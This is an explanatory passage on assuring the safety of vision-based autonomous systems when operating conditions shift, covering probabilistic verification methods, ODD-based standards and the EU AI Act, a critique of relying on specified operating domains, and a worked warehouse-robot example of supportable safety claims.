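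In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) add a check against the new conditions. They build an interval model from data in the original environment and use it to calculate a minimum probability of safe behaviour. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely the true error probabilities there are to fall within the old intervals.

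Suppose the safety proof holds if the network recognises between 85% and 95% of collision courses. If the network recognises 180 of 200 in a new warehouse, and every recognition rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that its true rate is in that range is about 97%. If it recognises 170, the probability is about 46%, and the old proof offers little assurance for the new warehouse.

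In Peper and colleagues' main experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a target despite errors in estimating its position. The check gave a confidence of 0.65 to 0.78 in four runs in the original environment and zero in each of ten shifted environments, where the agent succeeded between 2.5% and 50.5% of the time. The check separated the two groups perfectly, but the experiment left out smaller shifts, where a developer would most need the check, because the researchers couldn't clearly classify them as inside or outside the model.

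They also report the median confidence over all the agent's positions, because the minimum was unstable where data were scarce. Half of the positions could therefore have a lower confidence than the reported one, possibly including the dangerous ones. Even in the original environment, where the agent succeeded every time, the combined guarantee is only 65% to 78% confidence that it succeeds at least 58% of the time. Wider intervals would raise the confidence but lower the guaranteed success rate.

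The check needs the true positions as well as the network's estimates, so it is no substitute for labelled data from the new environment.

### What standards and laws ask

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid observe that standards for autonomous systems are converging on a rigorously defined ODD. They cite SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, and the 2024 concept paper on AI from EASA, the European aviation regulator. Under SAE J3016, an ODD can include limits on the environment, location, time of day, traffic and type of road.

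ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without any fault, for example when a working camera system misreads an unusual scene. Developers who follow it look for hazardous scenarios beyond those they already know and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, specifically covers AI in road vehicles.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their lifecycle, and providers have to declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. It doesn't set a minimum accuracy or require a particular test on OOD data. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

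Regulators in the US, Canada and the UK published joint principles for medical devices in 2021, which call for tests under clinically relevant conditions and monitoring after release. Like Article 15, the principles leave it to the developer to justify what level of accuracy is sufficient.

### Specified and actual operating conditions

Ryan and McDermid think this reliance on the ODD is a mistake. People describe an ODD in terms that matter to them, such as rain, fog and road type, but a network processes arrays of numbers and may fail for reasons that no such description mentions. In their example, an object detector labels street art on a building as a bus. They also cite the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

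They think a more detailed ODD, more tests of rare cases and more training data would close only a few of the gaps, may be disproportionately costly, and could create false confidence. They would rather probe the trained network to find which conditions it can handle. Engineers could then deal with each gap elsewhere in the system, for example by adding another sensor, and would retrain the network only if the risk were severe and there were no better remedy.

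Some evidence from materials science and driving suggests that a developer who lists conditions by name may test many that cause no trouble and miss others that do. Li and colleagues found that leaving a chemical element or a type of crystal out of the training data often left test data that wasn't really new to the network. Koh and colleagues' driving network did no worse outside daylight hours.

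The case for testing against the specified ODD is that people have to be able to act on the claim. A warehouse manager can see that the lights are off, but not that an image falls in a sparse region of the network's features. Probing also has no established method. Ryan and McDermid say they don't know how feasible it is, since someone would have to translate the network's internal representation into real-world conditions, and each retraining could change the result.

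Probing, like the search in DESIGNATE, also finds failures without measuring how often they occur. The risk calculation for the robot needs a failure rate, which has to come from a sample of the conditions in which the robot will work. Probing would therefore be most useful for deciding which conditions to add to the ODD tests or exclude from the ODD. It can't replace those tests unless someone finds a way to get rates from it.

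### Two claims

Suppose the robot's developers test the network in six warehouses that were absent from its training data, with 2,000 collision courses in each. It recognises 96%, 94%, 93%, 91%, 90% and 90% of them, and the other figures in the model hold at every site. The evidence supports this claim:

> In the six tested warehouses, under the lighting and traffic conditions recorded during testing, the robot has a probability of at least 0.9 of passing three waypoints without a collision. This assumes that the network recognises at least 88.1% of collision courses, that its errors are independent, and that no more than 25% of nearby machines are on a collision course. The operator will suspend use if monitoring shows that an assumption no longer holds.

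Even the two lowest results are high enough, since their 95% confidence intervals extend down only to 88.7%. The same evidence doesn't support a broader claim:

> In any warehouse within the operational design domain, the robot has a probability of at least 0.9 of passing three waypoints without a collision, because its network recognised 92% of collision courses in warehouses absent from its training data.

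The 92% is an average over six sites. If the sites are a random sample and their results are roughly normally distributed, the 95% prediction interval for a seventh warehouse runs from about 86% to 99%. At the lower end, the robot would complete only 88% of its journeys without a collision. To make the broader claim, the developers would need a more accurate network, a more cautious controller or tests in many more warehouses.
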